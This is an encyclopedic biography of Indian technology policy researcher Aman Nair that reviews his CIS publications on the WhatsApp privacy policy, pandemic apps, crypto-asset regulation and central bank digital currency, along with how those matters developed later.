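# Aman Nair: education and career in Indian technology policy

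## Education, post and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society

Aman Nair is an Indian technology policy researcher. He worked at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit that studies the internet and digital technology, and later moved to Digital Futures Lab (DFL), which describes itself as an interdisciplinary research and advisory firm working on technology and society in India and the wider developing world. His dated CIS publications are from 2021 and 2022 and cover a messaging app, online marketplaces, the software the Indian state used against Covid-19, and crypto-assets, which are digital assets recorded on a blockchain (a shared ledger copied across many computers). Public information about his career comes from a few short author notes, one institutional biography and the dates on his writing.

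CIS dates from July 2008, according to *Centre for Internet and Society*, a summary of its 2012–13 annual report. It is based in Bengaluru and New Delhi, according to Krishna's *CIS Team*. It works on digital accessibility for people with disabilities, intellectual property, open data and free software, telecommunications reform, privacy and cybersecurity, and a separate team supports Wikipedia and its sister projects in Indian languages. Besides academic research, CIS staff write policy briefs and newspaper articles and send comments to ministries on draft rules. Nair's work appeared in the internet governance section of the CIS website.

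Three research areas recur in his career. One is digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems, such as identity, payment or health registries, on which public services run. India has many such systems. *Techno-solutionist Responses to COVID-19* (Sinha, Bedi and Nair, 2021) begins its account with the National e-Governance Plan of 2006, whose first projects digitised taxation, company regulation, passports and pensions. The plan later extended to health care, schooling, policing and housing. Aadhaar, India's biometric national identity number, is the best-known system of this kind. Co-WIN, the government's platform for Covid-19 vaccine registration and certificates, is more recent.

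Platform governance covers the rules that states and companies set for online services such as messaging apps and marketplaces. These include a ministry's consumer rules for online shops and the terms on which a messaging app passes data to its parent company. Fintech, or financial technology, means digital tools for payments, lending, investment and money.

### Education and job titles

Nair has a degree in economics and international relations from Sciences Po, the French university best known for political science. The only public information about his education is one sentence in the author note to *CIS Report on Regulation of Private Crypto-Assets in India* (Nair, Kharbanda and Gupta, 2021), which does not include the level of the degree or the year he finished it.

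The same note, from December 2021, lists Nair as a policy officer at CIS who works on fintech, data governance (the rules for who may collect, hold and share data) and digital cooperatives. Digital cooperatives, also called platform cooperatives, are online services that their workers or users own and govern. Half a year earlier, in a note under *At the Heart of Crypto Investing, There is Tether* (2021), the editors of the Indian news site The Wire had described him more broadly as a CIS researcher specialising in financial technologies and the digital economy.

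A later biography, published by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, after he had moved to DFL, describes a somewhat more senior role. According to ORF's *Aman Nair*, he had been a researcher at CIS and had led its Financial and Commercial Tech agenda, which covered how technology relates to financialisation (the growing weight of financial markets and motives in an economy) in India.

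The two accounts are compatible, because "policy officer" is a job title and leading an agenda is a responsibility, and one person can easily have both in a small organisation. CIS's staff list supports this reading. Krishna lists programme and policy officers under a separate heading from senior staff, which would mean that Nair led work on a subject without holding a senior post, though the list dates from 2024 and the grades may have changed. The author note of December 2021 also mentions a fintech research agenda, in the entry for Nair's co-author Vipul Kharbanda, but doesn't name anyone as its head. Nair may have taken charge after that date, or he may already have been in charge without the note recording it. The ORF biography is undated and gives no dates, so it doesn't settle when he took charge.

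His publications fit the claim reasonably well. He is the first-named author of the crypto-asset report and the only author of *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2022), a policy brief on digital money that a central bank issues and owes to the holder. His work on online marketplaces is hard to classify as fintech, but it would fit under "commercial" in the agenda's name.

### When he joined CIS

Nair was writing for CIS by March 2021, the date of *The Competition Law Case Against Whatsapp's 2021 Privacy Policy Alteration*, an issue brief he wrote with Arindrajit Basu (Nair and Basu, 2021). No earlier securely dated work of his is known. The brief cites a newspaper report of 9 March 2021, so they were still writing it then. Another footnote suggests he may have started slightly earlier, because it cites a news article consulted on 15 January, eleven days after WhatsApp announced the policy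 change the brief examines. It is impossible to tell whether Nair or Basu consulted the article.

A byline is weaker evidence of a post at CIS than a job title, because CIS published work by at least one undergraduate in the same year. The first dated statement that Nair worked there is the author note in The Wire from 30 June 2021.

The CIS website wrongly gives an earlier date, 31 December 2020, for two items on Centre for Internet and Society's *Aman Nair*, a page that lists the ten latest items uploaded from his account. One is a paper on company accounts that its author finished in June 2021. The other is Nair's *CIS Seminar Series* (2021), a call for contributions to a seminar on misinformation, which has a deadline of 25 August for abstracts and was last modified on 11 August 2021.

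The clearest case is *Pandemic Technology takes its Toll on Data Privacy* (Nair and Bedi, 2021), a newspaper article on pandemic apps that has the same stamp of 31 December 2020 on the CIS website. The Deccan Herald, an Indian daily, published the article on 13 June 2021, and it discusses a court direction of 2 June 2021. The error also appears on a post by Nair's CIS colleague Cheshta Arora. *CIS Seminar Series*, the call for the second seminar in the series, is stamped 31 December 2020 but cites an academic paper from 2022.

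The other date stamps on Nair's account page look sound. Each falls a little after the date of the work itself: one day for the article in The Wire, two weeks for the brief on central bank money, and about six weeks for the crypto-asset report. The list also seems to run from newest to oldest, and the seminar call appears between items dated 27 July 2021 and 1 July 2021, which fits its August deadline. The 31 December 2020 date is most likely a placeholder supplied by the website's software or its editors. Whatever the cause, it is not evidence that Nair was at CIS in 2020.

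Nair was on the CIS staff by the end of June 2021 at the latest, and probably by March, but he could have joined some time before that. CIS's staff pages do not show when he joined. He is missing from the list that Krishna last modified in June 2024, by which time he may well have left, and from a second page that lists only four people. No newsletter or annual report mentioning his appointment has been found.

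### Colleagues and their part in the work

Nair, who had a degree in economics and international relations, wrote most of his CIS publications with other people, and nearly all the co-authors whose training is on record were lawyers. The co-authors did not say who wrote what, so it is not known whether he wrote the economic passages of the joint papers, such as the analysis of WhatsApp's market position. The order of names is also a poor guide. *Comments on proposed amendments to the Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules, 2020* (Kharbanda, Nair and colleagues, 2021), addressed to the Indian consumer affairs ministry, listed Nair second of four, but the web page where Kharbanda and colleagues posted the same comments six days later listed him last.

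Arindrajit Basu co-wrote the WhatsApp brief with Nair and was one of four people who wrote the e-commerce comments. Lawfare's *Arindrajit Basu* lists him as a research manager at CIS, focusing on the geopolitics and constitutionality of emerging technologies. He earned his first law degree at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata and a master's in public international law at Cambridge. By 2024 he was a non-resident fellow of CIS.

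Pallavi Bedi wrote about the pandemic with Nair, in the Deccan Herald article and, a month later, in a longer piece with Amber Sinha for the *Economic & Political Weekly*, an Indian journal. Krishna lists her as a senior researcher on privacy and data protection, with law degrees from the National Law Institute University in Bhopal and the Fletcher School in the United States. She edited and reviewed the WhatsApp brief, in which Nair and Basu cite an analysis of the new privacy policy that she and Shweta Reddy had published in January 2021.

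Vipul Kharbanda, a non-resident fellow of CIS who concentrated on fintech, appears most often among Nair's colleagues. He was a lawyer from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore who had worked for two and a half years at a corporate law firm in Bombay. He helped to edit and review the WhatsApp brief in March 2021, co-wrote the e-commerce comments in July and the crypto-asset report in December, and reviewed Nair's brief on central bank money in June 2022. Because he reviewed Nair's work at both the start and end of the dated record, his role as reviewer in 2022 does not show whether Nair had taken over the fintech agenda by then.

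At the time of the crypto-asset report, Aryan Gupta was in the third year of a law degree at the Rajiv Gandhi National University of Law in Punjab, majoring in law and economics. He had already written *Cryptocurrency in Financial Statements* (Gupta, 2021), which compares how companies in several countries must report their cryptocurrency holdings. Kharbanda, Basu and Nair edited that paper, and six months later Gupta co-wrote the crypto-asset report with two of them. Nair's editing of the paper is the first sign of him supervising somebody else's research.

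Gurshabad Grover edited and reviewed the WhatsApp brief with Bedi and Kharbanda. On his website, Grover describes himself as a technologist and legal researcher and says he previously led CIS's research on internet governance and civil liberties. He did not co-write any of the dated publications with Nair. Karan Saini reviewed the later crypto-asset report.

### Roles and dated publications

Nair's account page lists ten items, including Gupta's paper, which Nair only edited. An upload from his account therefore does not prove that he wrote the document. It is also unclear whether he wrote two other uploads, an issue brief on the regulation of crypto-asset advertising (25 May 2022) and a paper on non-financial uses of blockchain (28 June 2022), because the page lists no authors for them.

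The authorship of eight other items is clear, and each is linked to the same Aman Nair through CIS, which published five itself and republished the three press and journal articles under his name. The ORF biography is also his, since it lists CIS as his previous employer and finance as his subject there.

| Date | Role or title | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *The Competition Law Case Against Whatsapp's 2021 Privacy Policy Alteration*, CIS issue brief | Arindrajit Basu |
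| 13 June 2021 | *Pandemic Technology takes its Toll on Data Privacy*, Deccan Herald | Pallavi Bedi |
| 30 June 2021 | Role: researcher at CIS, according to The Wire | – |
| 30 June 2021 | *At the Heart of Crypto Investing, There is Tether*, The Wire | None |
| 17 July 2021 | *Techno-solutionist Responses to COVID-19*, Economic & Political Weekly | Amber Sinha, Pallavi Bedi |
| 21 July 2021 | *Comments on proposed amendments to the Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules, 2020*, CIS | Vipul Kharbanda, Rajat Misra, Arindrajit Basu |
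| 11 August 2021 (last modified) | *CIS Seminar Series*, call for contributions on information disorder | None |
| 15 December 2021 | Role: policy officer at CIS, according to Nair and colleagues | – |
| 15 December 2021 | *CIS Report on Regulation of Private Crypto-Assets in India* | Vipul Kharbanda, Aryan Gupta |
| 20 June 2022 | *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, CIS policy brief | None |
| No date | Role: lead of the Financial and Commercial Tech agenda at CIS, according to ORF | – |
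| No date, after CIS | Role: research associate and project coordinator of the Responsible Technology Initiative at DFL, according to ORF | – |

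## Work on platforms and pandemic health technology, 2021

### The WhatsApp privacy policy brief

In a March 2021 issue brief, Nair and Arindrajit Basu considered whether WhatsApp broke Indian competition law by changing its privacy policy. On 4 January 2021, the messaging app announced that users would have to accept wider data sharing with its parent company, Facebook (now Meta), or stop using the service. WhatsApp first set a deadline of 8 February, then moved it to 15 May after users complained. On 13 January, it said the change affected messages to businesses, not private chats. Nair and Basu accepted that message content stayed encrypted, but argued that Facebook would still gain from metadata (information about a message, such as who sent it and when) because its business depends on targeted advertising.

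Nair and Basu thought India's competition law would benefit from an update for large technology companies, but that the existing law was enough for this case. They therefore relied on tests that the Competition Commission of India (CCI), the national regulator, had already applied to WhatsApp. Under the Competition Act of 2002, the CCI first defines the relevant market, meaning the products and territory within which firms compete. It then decides whether the firm is dominant in that market and, because dominance alone is legal, whether it has abused that dominance.

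The Commission had already taken the first step in 2020, when it placed WhatsApp in the Indian market for "over-the-top" smartphone messaging apps, which send messages over the internet instead of the phone network's text service. It placed Facebook in a different market, social networking. That could have weakened the case, since strength in one market does not automatically count in another. But the Commission had also observed that the two companies belonged to one group and drew strength from each other's position, and Nair and Basu based much of their analysis on this observation.

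The Commission had also twice found WhatsApp to be dominant. Nair and Basu added that WhatsApp had 530 million users in India, according to a government figure from early 2021, and that the second most used messaging app, Facebook Messenger, had the same owner. They expected the companies to cite YouTube's huge Indian audience as proof of competition. They argued that YouTube is neither a messaging app nor a social network, and that Facebook had drawn the same distinction in internal documents produced before a US congressional committee.

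They also explained why rivals would struggle to catch up. A messaging app becomes more useful as more of a person's contacts join it, which economists call a network effect. WhatsApp users can't exchange messages with users of other apps, so anyone who leaves has to persuade their contacts to leave too, or keep several accounts. Data gives the group a further advantage, because a company that knows more about its users can earn more from advertising and spend the money on a better service, which attracts more users. Nair and Basu conceded that this advantage applied to WhatsApp only through Facebook, because WhatsApp's own business did not run on advertising. They also argued that money from Facebook, which had bought more than 60 companies, gave WhatsApp the power to buy competitors, but they gave no example of either company buying an Indian messaging rival.

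The hardest step was abuse, because the Commission had cleared WhatsApp both times. The first case was about a 2016 privacy policy that also allowed data sharing with Facebook. (Nair and Basu call the decision the 2016 order, after its case number, but the Commission itself dates it to 2017.) The Commission gave four main reasons:

- Users had 30 days to opt out of the sharing.
- The sharing had legitimate purposes, such as improving the product and fighting spam.
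- Breaches of privacy and information technology law were outside the Commission's remit.
- WhatsApp's zero price was not predatory, since other messaging apps were also free and users could easily switch.

Nair and Basu called the second reason "entirely flawed". They did not see how sharing more data would improve security, and they regarded "improving user experience" as a euphemism for better-targeted advertising. Against the fourth, they argued that users pay for free apps with their data, and that switching apps is of little use if all of a user's contacts stay behind. A government committee on competition law had concluded in 2019 that the Act's definition of price already covered data. In a footnote, Nair and Basu suggested that WhatsApp might be charging an excessive price by taking more data for the same service. They did not pursue this argument because the Commission had so far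 rejected claims of excessive pricing and had no accurate way to measure it.

The second case, in 2020, was about WhatsApp Pay, a payment service that came installed with the messaging app. The Commission found no unfair condition, because users had to register for payments separately and could keep messaging without registering.

Nair and Basu drew a two-part test of user choice from these two rulings. The explicit part is whether the company lets users refuse a new practice and keep the service. The implicit part is whether users can in fact go on using the original service without the addition. They argued that the 2021 policy failed both parts, because it had no opt-out and users could not separate messaging from data sharing. In their view, it therefore broke section 4(2)(a)(i) of the Act, which forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair or discriminatory conditions on their customers.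 They noted that the Commission had already used this provision against Google in 2018, when it ruled that the company had unfairly favoured its own flight search even though users could still look for other travel sites.

The explicit part of this argument is strong, since the opt-out had been a main reason for clearing WhatsApp the first time. The implicit part is weaker because WhatsApp described business messaging as optional, which makes it seem somewhat like the payment service the Commission had allowed. Nair and Basu wrote that users had to share data if they wanted to use WhatsApp "and engage with businesses", but did not explain how the policy would affect someone who never messaged a business.

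### What became of the WhatsApp case

Nair and Basu ended the brief by expressing surprise that India had not used competition law against the exploitative practices of foreign technology companies. The Commission had opened a case on the new policy on 19 January 2021, on its own initiative and in response to press reports. Nair and Basu were still writing in March and seem not to have known about it. The brief therefore did not prompt the case, and there is no sign that it influenced the outcome. The overlap between the brief and the Commission's reasoning is unsurprising, because Nair and Basu drew on the Commission's earlier decisions.

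On 24 March 2021 the Competition Commission of India ordered a full investigation. In its order, *In Re* (2021), the Commission relied on its 2020 finding that WhatsApp was dominant and called the earlier opt-out a "critical consideration" in the decision to clear the company. It also addressed defences that Nair and Basu had not discussed. WhatsApp said it would continue to honour opt-outs from 2016 and that the update did not widen its ability to share data with Facebook. The Commission replied that the new policy contained no exception for people who had opted out, and left the second claim for its investigators to check. WhatsApp also argued that the case was premature because the policy was not yet in force. The Commission disagreed because users were already receiving prompts to accept it.

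The Commission's answer on optional features was firmer than Nair and Basu's. Everyone had to agree to the sharing to keep using WhatsApp, including people who used no other Facebook service. The policy also covered data well beyond people's messages to businesses, such as battery level, signal strength and location.

Nair and Basu described personal data as a kind of price, whereas the Commission treated weaker data protection as a loss of quality. The Commission's approach avoids having to work out what the data is worth, because a service can get worse while its price stays at zero. The Commission was also concerned that data from WhatsApp could help Facebook shut rivals out of online display advertising. Its findings were provisional, and it gave its investigators 60 days to report.

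The Commission issued its final decision more than three and a half years later, on 18 November 2024. It found that the policy was an abuse of dominance, fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, and barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with Meta's other companies for advertising. According to Storyboard18's *NCLAT partly quashes CCI order against Meta, lifts data-sharing ban on WhatsApp*, the Commission also required WhatsApp to explain the purpose of each category of data it collected and prohibited it from making data sharing a condition of using the app in India.

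Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT), which ruled in November 2025. The tribunal kept the fine but removed the five-year ban and rejected the finding that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its position in display advertising, Thyagarajan reported for Bar and Bench. It upheld the finding under section 4(2)(a)(i), the provision Nair and Basu had relied on, and another on denying competitors access to the market, according to *NCLAT modifies CCI order on WhatsApp Meta data sharing*. On 15 December 2025 the tribunal clarified that WhatsApp needed users' express consent to share data for any purpose other than WhatsApp itself, including advertising, and that users must be able to withdraw that consent. The companies had three months to comply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta, WhatsApp to comply with NCLAT data sharing rules by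 March 16*.

The dispute then went to the Supreme Court. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, the judges called the policy a "decent way" of stealing private data and threatened to dismiss WhatsApp and Meta's appeal unless the companies undertook not to share user data, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*. Later that month the companies dropped their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and promised to comply by 16 March. Their main appeals remained open, The Hitavada reported in *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*. The Commission had also appealed, and the court planned to hear both sides' appeals in April, according to NewKerala's *Meta, WhatsApp to Comply with Data Consent Rules by March 16*. It is unclear whether that hearing took place.

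The regulator and the tribunal have both agreed with Nair and Basu's central claim that forcing users to accept the policy imposed an unfair condition under existing law. The Supreme Court could still overturn that finding.

### Comments on the e-commerce rules

Nair's other work on platforms in 2021 responded to a government consultation. The Department of Consumer Affairs (2021) invited comments between 21 June and 21 July on changes to its e-commerce rules, and CIS dated its comments 21 July.

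Kharbanda and colleagues, including Nair, supported the aim of protecting online shoppers but thought several of the proposed rules would raise costs, which shops might pass on to customers. They wanted duties to depend on a company's size, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones. The draft rules also barred online marketplaces from selling goods under their own brands, although physical shops could sell theirs. Instead of a ban, the group suggested limits on how marketplaces promote related sellers and share data with them.

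The ministry wanted to include abuse of dominance in its consumer rules. Nair and his CIS co-authors asked it to drop the idea because consumer tribunals had little experience of competition law and companies might choose whichever body suited them best. They accepted that a combined system could work in countries such as Australia and the Netherlands, where one authority handles both subjects, but India has separate authorities. In the WhatsApp brief, Nair and Basu had wanted the Competition Commission to act against large platforms, and this recommendation would keep that job with the Commission.

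In the comments, the authors also asked for stronger privacy rules in e-commerce until Parliament passed a general data protection law, which India did not have at the time. They objected to a proposal to make online shops give information to law enforcement agencies, because the ministry was writing the rules under the Consumer Protection Act, which gave it no power to require this.

### Pandemic apps and privacy

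On 13 June 2021, the Deccan Herald published an article on pandemic technology by Nair and Pallavi Bedi, which also focuses on the lack of a data protection law. Its author note lists Nair as a policy officer at CIS. This is the earliest dated statement of his post, ahead of the 30 June note in The Wire.

Indian authorities at all levels launched more than 70 Covid-19 apps in 2020. The best known was Aarogya Setu, the central government's contact-tracing app, which collected each user's name, age, sex, profession and location. Nair and Bedi (2021) objected that no specific law governed the app, so no legislation limited how officials could use the data. The government had promised to use it only to trace the virus, but Nair and Bedi cited reports from Kulgam, a district in Jammu and Kashmir, that officials had shared data from the app with police. They did not say how much data the police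 had received or for what purpose.

The government also presented Aarogya Setu as voluntary, but made it compulsory for its own officials and for air and rail passengers. It later withdrew the travel order. It first required private employers to make their staff install the app, then softened this to a "best effort" duty. In practice, some workers still had no choice, especially delivery workers and others in the gig economy whose platforms insisted on it.

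State governments' apps attracted less attention. Most had no privacy policy or only a vague one, and users often could not find out who would hold their data and for how long, or whether the police could see it.

Nair and Bedi then turned to vaccination. The Co-WIN website had no privacy policy until the Delhi High Court issued directions on 2 June 2021, months after vaccinations began. People registering had to upload proof of identity, and Aadhaar was one of seven accepted documents. The health ministry said Aadhaar was not compulsory, but according to press reports, some vaccination centres insisted on it even for people who had registered with another document.

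People who used Aadhaar to register for vaccination could also find a unique health identity number on their certificate, which the government was introducing under a new health data policy. Co-WIN's privacy policy described the number as opt-in, but Nair and Bedi cited a report that the authorities had already created numbers for some people without their consent. If the report was accurate, vaccination had become a way to enrol people in a separate scheme. On this point, as on Kulgam, Nair and Bedi relied on other people's reporting rather than their own investigation.

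Nair and Bedi also considered the argument that controlling the pandemic justified some loss of privacy. They replied that the technology had not worked well enough for that, mainly because so many people were offline. India had about 750 million internet subscribers and an estimated 1.3 billion people, or roughly 58 subscribers for every 100 people. This ratio is only a rough guide to access, since one person can have two subscriptions and a family can share a phone. But even a generous estimate leaves hundreds of millions of people without easy access to an app or website.

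Aarogya Setu had too few users to trace infections well. Citing research from Maulana Azad Medical College, Nair and Bedi attributed this to inequality, poor education and a lack of smartphones. They added that distrust over privacy had put people off. They gave no figures for downloads or infections traced, so readers cannot tell how far short the app fell.

The exclusion argument is stronger for Co-WIN, because people had to register online to get a vaccine. According to Nair and Bedi, this requirement was hardest on migrant and informal workers, sex workers, LGBTQIA+ people, and the urban and rural poor. When vaccination opened to people aged 18 to 45, those with technical skills used automated programs on the website. The Supreme Court had raised similar concerns about whether the government could vaccinate everyone this way.

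In 2023, two years after the article, India passed the general law that Nair and Bedi had found missing, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. People cannot yet rely on all of it. In 2026 the government was still putting it into operation and did not expect full enforcement until later in the decade, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Supreme Court Raises Red Flags Over Meta, WhatsApp Data Practices*. Media companies are also challenging the Act in the Supreme Court because it has no exemption for journalism, Roy and Chatterjee reported in October 2026 in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. It is unclear how the health identity scheme handles consent in 2026.

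### Artificial intelligence in this work

AI has only a small part in Nair's work from 2021. The Deccan Herald article mentions facial recognition twice, in cameras that alerted police when somebody broke quarantine and in a government plan to use it with Aadhaar to check people's identity before vaccinating them. Nair and Bedi objected to facial recognition, as they did to the other pandemic tools, because the government was using it without a legal framework. They did not discuss how accurate the technology was or how it worked.

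CIS later published a much more detailed study of AI in Indian health care, *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024), which used surveys and interviews to examine where developers get medical data and whether anyone audits their systems. Aman Nair does not appear in the credits, which list six people for research and writing. Bedi supported the research and reviewed the report. Anjana R Nair, who also supported the research, is a different person.

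## Financial technology research and the move to Digital Futures Lab, from December 2021

### The report on private crypto-assets

Nair's longest known work for CIS is a 90-page report, excluding notes, on how India should regulate private crypto-assets (those not issued by a state). It is dated 15 December 2021, but CIS released it on 27 January 2022 with a summary by Nair, Kharbanda and Gupta (2022), *Report on Regulation of Private Crypto-assets in India*.

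The government had promised a cryptocurrency bill for the winter session of Parliament, and the only published draft, from 2019, would have banned private cryptocurrencies. Nair and colleagues reported that more than 15 million Indians had invested, and that the Indian market had grown from about $923 million in April 2020 to $6.6 billion in May 2021.

The report is a desk study that compares crypto-assets with the definitions in Indian financial statutes and reviews central bank circulars and more than 30 answers that ministers had given in Parliament since January 2018. Ministers repeatedly said the government collected no data on crypto transactions, which helps explain why the report's market figures come from a newspaper. The answers also show official policy changing. In early August 2021 a minister said any law would follow a government committee's advice to ban private cryptocurrencies,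 but by late November ministers were talking about a bill to regulate them.

The paper also summarised the rules in 11 foreign jurisdictions. China had banned all crypto activity, and El Salvador had made bitcoin legal tender. The other nine, including the European Union, the United States and Singapore, allowed crypto-assets without making them legal tender.

Much of the report is about which Indian regulator, if any, had authority over crypto-assets. Indian financial regulators supervise instruments that the law defines, and most crypto-assets did not fit the definitions. Foreign exchange law defines "currency" as a list of instruments such as banknotes, cheques and credit cards, and any similar instruments that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, adds. The RBI had not added crypto-assets. A prepaid payment instrument, such as a mobile wallet, holds a fixed sum, whereas the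 price of bitcoin changes daily. Nair and colleagues concluded that most crypto-assets were at least movable property and goods. Exchanges therefore fell outside the financial regulators' rules, and most checked customers' identities voluntarily.

This left a gap in India's currency controls. A person could buy crypto-assets with rupees on an Indian exchange, move them to a private wallet and send them to someone abroad, who could sell them for dollars. Technically, nobody would have exchanged rupees for dollars, but the effect would be the same, and no authorised currency dealer would have seen the transaction.

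In April 2018, the RBI had told banks to stop serving crypto businesses. The Supreme Court struck down that order in March 2020. It accepted that the RBI had the power to regulate crypto-assets, but found the order disproportionate because the RBI had not shown any harm to the banks it supervised or considered milder measures. The report's interim plan relies on the same power.

### The case against crypto-assets, and against a ban

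Nair and colleagues wrote more about the drawbacks of crypto-assets than the benefits. The benefits they listed were records that are hard to falsify, easier payments across borders, and digital certificates of ownership that could help artists earn royalties. They said bitcoin was a poor store of value, having fallen by as much as 47% in 2021, and too slow for everyday shopping. Bitcoin mining, the computing work that adds transactions to the ledger, used more electricity than the Netherlands. It also favoured large operators with lower costs, and a group that controlled most of the computing power could attack the network.

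They also doubted that crypto-assets would save people money. A blockchain can confirm that a payment has gone through, but not that the goods have arrived, and the buyer can't reverse the payment. Strangers would therefore need an escrow service to hold the money until delivery, and its fees would replace the bank's. The report cites research on El Salvador finding that sending money home in bitcoin usually cost more than ordinary methods. If many people adopted a private crypto-asset, the central bank would lose some control over the money supply.

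Crime was another objection. Nair and colleagues cited an estimate that 46% of bitcoin transactions up to April 2017 had an illegal purpose, although they misprinted the start of the period as January 2019. They also described frauds such as fake exchanges and "pump and dump" schemes, in which holders talk up a price and then sell.

Most of these objections apply much more to bitcoin as everyday money than as an investment, which the report says was already its main use. For investors, the main dangers are fraud and sudden losses, and consumer protection rules can deal with at least some of these dangers.

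The paper argued that a ban on crypto-assets would drive trading underground, closer to crime, and deprive India of any useful inventions the technology might produce. The evidence for the first claim is weak. The summary states as fact that earlier calls for a ban had pushed crypto-assets into the black market, while the chapter on recommendations says only that a ban could do so. The paper also treats the RBI's 2018 order as proof that a regulator can control the market through the exchanges. This suggests that a ban would have reduced trading more than the paper allowed, though it doesn't quite contradict the argument, since people can still trade directly with each other when exchanges lose their banks.

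### What the report recommended

In the short term, the authors wanted the government to place crypto-assets in an existing financial category, even though none fitted well. The government could declare them derivatives, which would put them under the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, or the RBI could treat them as a payment system. Either regulator could then apply its existing identity and money-laundering checks to exchanges while Parliament worked on a proper law.

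That law would sort crypto-assets by purpose: payment, investment, or access to a product or service. It would regulate the assets but not blockchain itself, so that other industries could keep using the technology. Exchanges, storage services and issuers would need a licence, an idea taken from New York and from the EU's proposed rules. Licence holders would have to publish accurate information about risks and handle complaints, and might also have to keep minimum capital and audit their cybersecurity. People investing their own money and shops accepting crypto-assets would not need a licence. The paper favoured SEBI as the main regulator because most users treated crypto-assets as investments, but recommended that the RBI supervise foreign exchange. It also suggested limiting how much banks could hold in crypto-assets, so that a crash would not spread.

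The environmental proposals are less convincing. Nair and colleagues suggested taxing the pollution from mining and requiring large mines to use renewable energy. But they also suggested exempting miners from licensing, and did not explain how the state would then find the mines and check their electricity use.

They wanted separate rules for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually by matching a currency such as the dollar. Nair had already written about one of them, Tether, for The Wire. Traders use stablecoins to move between other crypto-assets, so a loss of confidence in one can spread through the whole market. If many holders ask for their money at the same time, the issuer may have to sell its reserves cheaply, which lowers the value of what remains and gives everyone else a reason to sell. The authors recommended extra duties for issuers, standards for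 every company that takes part in stablecoin transactions, and limits on banks' exposure. They described an American proposal to let only insured banks issue stablecoins, but did not include it in their recommendations for India.

CIS had published an earlier version for public consultation and later took it down. The only comments it posted with the final report were from Ripple, a blockchain payments company. According to CIS's *Excerpts from the comments received from Ripple*, the company agreed that India needed a separate framework and asked for broad principles instead of detailed rules. It also wanted the RBI to admit crypto services to its "sandbox", a scheme for companies to test products under supervision, and proposed a forum for regulators and industry.

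Ripple had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also published a white paper urging India to legalise cryptocurrency, according to Forkast's *Ripple proposes framework for India to regulate crypto assets*. Ripple's influence on the CIS report seems small. By Ripple's account, the draft already recommended a separate framework. The final recommendations call for consultation with industry but omit the sandbox.

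### Indian crypto law in 2026

India still has no dedicated crypto law. The bill promised in 2021 never became law, and the government says it will decide on any regulation only after international consultation, according to Singh, Ahmed and colleagues in *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*.

India has relied on tax and money-laundering law instead. Since 2022, it has taxed profits from crypto-assets at a flat 30%, with no deduction for losses, and required a further 1% deduction at source on every transaction. Since March 2023, exchanges and storage services have had to register with the government's Financial Intelligence Unit, check their customers and report suspicious transactions (Ahluwalia, Anand and Jain, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). Indians may hold stablecoins, but the law does not recognise them for payments.

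India has therefore done some of what Nair and colleagues recommended by avoiding a ban, clarifying the tax rules and applying money-laundering checks to exchanges. It has not passed their main long-term proposal, a dedicated law with licences and stablecoin rules. There is no sign that the report influenced any of this, and the Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering, had already recommended regulating exchanges.

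They had criticised the 2019 draft bill for defining cryptocurrency so broadly that it could cover almost anything used in a financial transaction, with or without a blockchain. Against their advice, the government reused most of that wording in the 2022 tax law to define a "virtual digital asset".

### Advertising, blockchain and digital money, 2022

Nair returned to that definition in May 2022 in a brief with Kharbanda, *CIS Issue Brief on regulating Crypto-asset advertising in India*. India's advertising industry had adopted the tax law's wording in its new code for crypto advertisements, and Nair and Kharbanda objected that the wording could cover the currency inside a video game. Their main complaint was that the code was voluntary. They compared it with SEBI's binding rules for mutual funds, which ban celebrities from advertisements, whereas the crypto code only called for celebrities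 to check the claims they were making. They wanted SEBI or the RBI to enforce the rules, with separate treatment for digital art. Celebrities may have been a smaller problem than social media influencers, who accounted for 447 of the 453 complaints about crypto advertising that the industry's standards council took up between January and May 2022, according to Singh (2022), in *Influencers behind 92% of misleading crypto ads in India, regulator finds*.

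In June, Kharbanda and Nair (2022) published *Analysing Non-Financial Use Cases of Blockchain in India*, a working paper that looked at land records, the verification of certificates and the supply of medicines. An Indian registrar confirms that a sale document is authentic but does not check that the seller owned the land, and some transfers within families leave no document at all. A blockchain could make later tampering with land records easier to detect, but it would also preserve any false claims entered in them. Kharbanda and Nair described a related weakness in "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. The programs rely on an outside source to report real-world events, and users have to trust that source.

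The two had already written about the subject in *CIS Comments on the National Strategy on Blockchain* (Kharbanda and Nair, 2021). Those comments, dated 15 February 2021, are Nair's earliest known dated work for CIS, about a month older than the WhatsApp brief.

Nair's brief on central bank digital currency also dates from June 2022. The RBI was planning a digital rupee and hoped it would bring poorer people into the financial system, make payments easier and remove the need for private crypto-assets. Nair doubted all three. India had about 60 internet subscriptions for every 100 people, and only 37 in rural areas. Popular payment apps worked in 10 or 11 languages, while the constitution recognises 22. People mostly bought crypto-assets to speculate, so a new way to pay would not replace them.

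He also warned that savers might move money out of commercial banks into the digital currency, especially in a crisis, leaving the banks with less to lend. As remedies, he suggested paying no interest on the currency and limiting how much each person could hold.

He used Nigeria for comparison, which had launched its e-Naira in October 2021. He liked its wallets for people without bank accounts, the simplest of which required only a phone number. But by December 2021 Nigerians had opened 666,000 wallets and made just 34,000 transactions, or about one for every 20 wallets. Nair still thought a digital rupee was worth introducing, as long as India also invested in internet access and digital skills.

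The RBI published its own concept paper in October 2022 and announced a pilot for banks later that month, according to Mondaq's primer on the paper. By 2026 several million people were using the digital rupee, and the RBI had enabled small payments without an internet connection, which partly addresses Nair's strongest objection. A pilot that began in Gujarat in February 2026 pays food subsidies to more than 26,000 families in digital rupees, a use close to one Nair had described. Ahluwalia and colleagues reported that only about 10 billion digital rupees were in circulation in March 2025, or less than ten per person.

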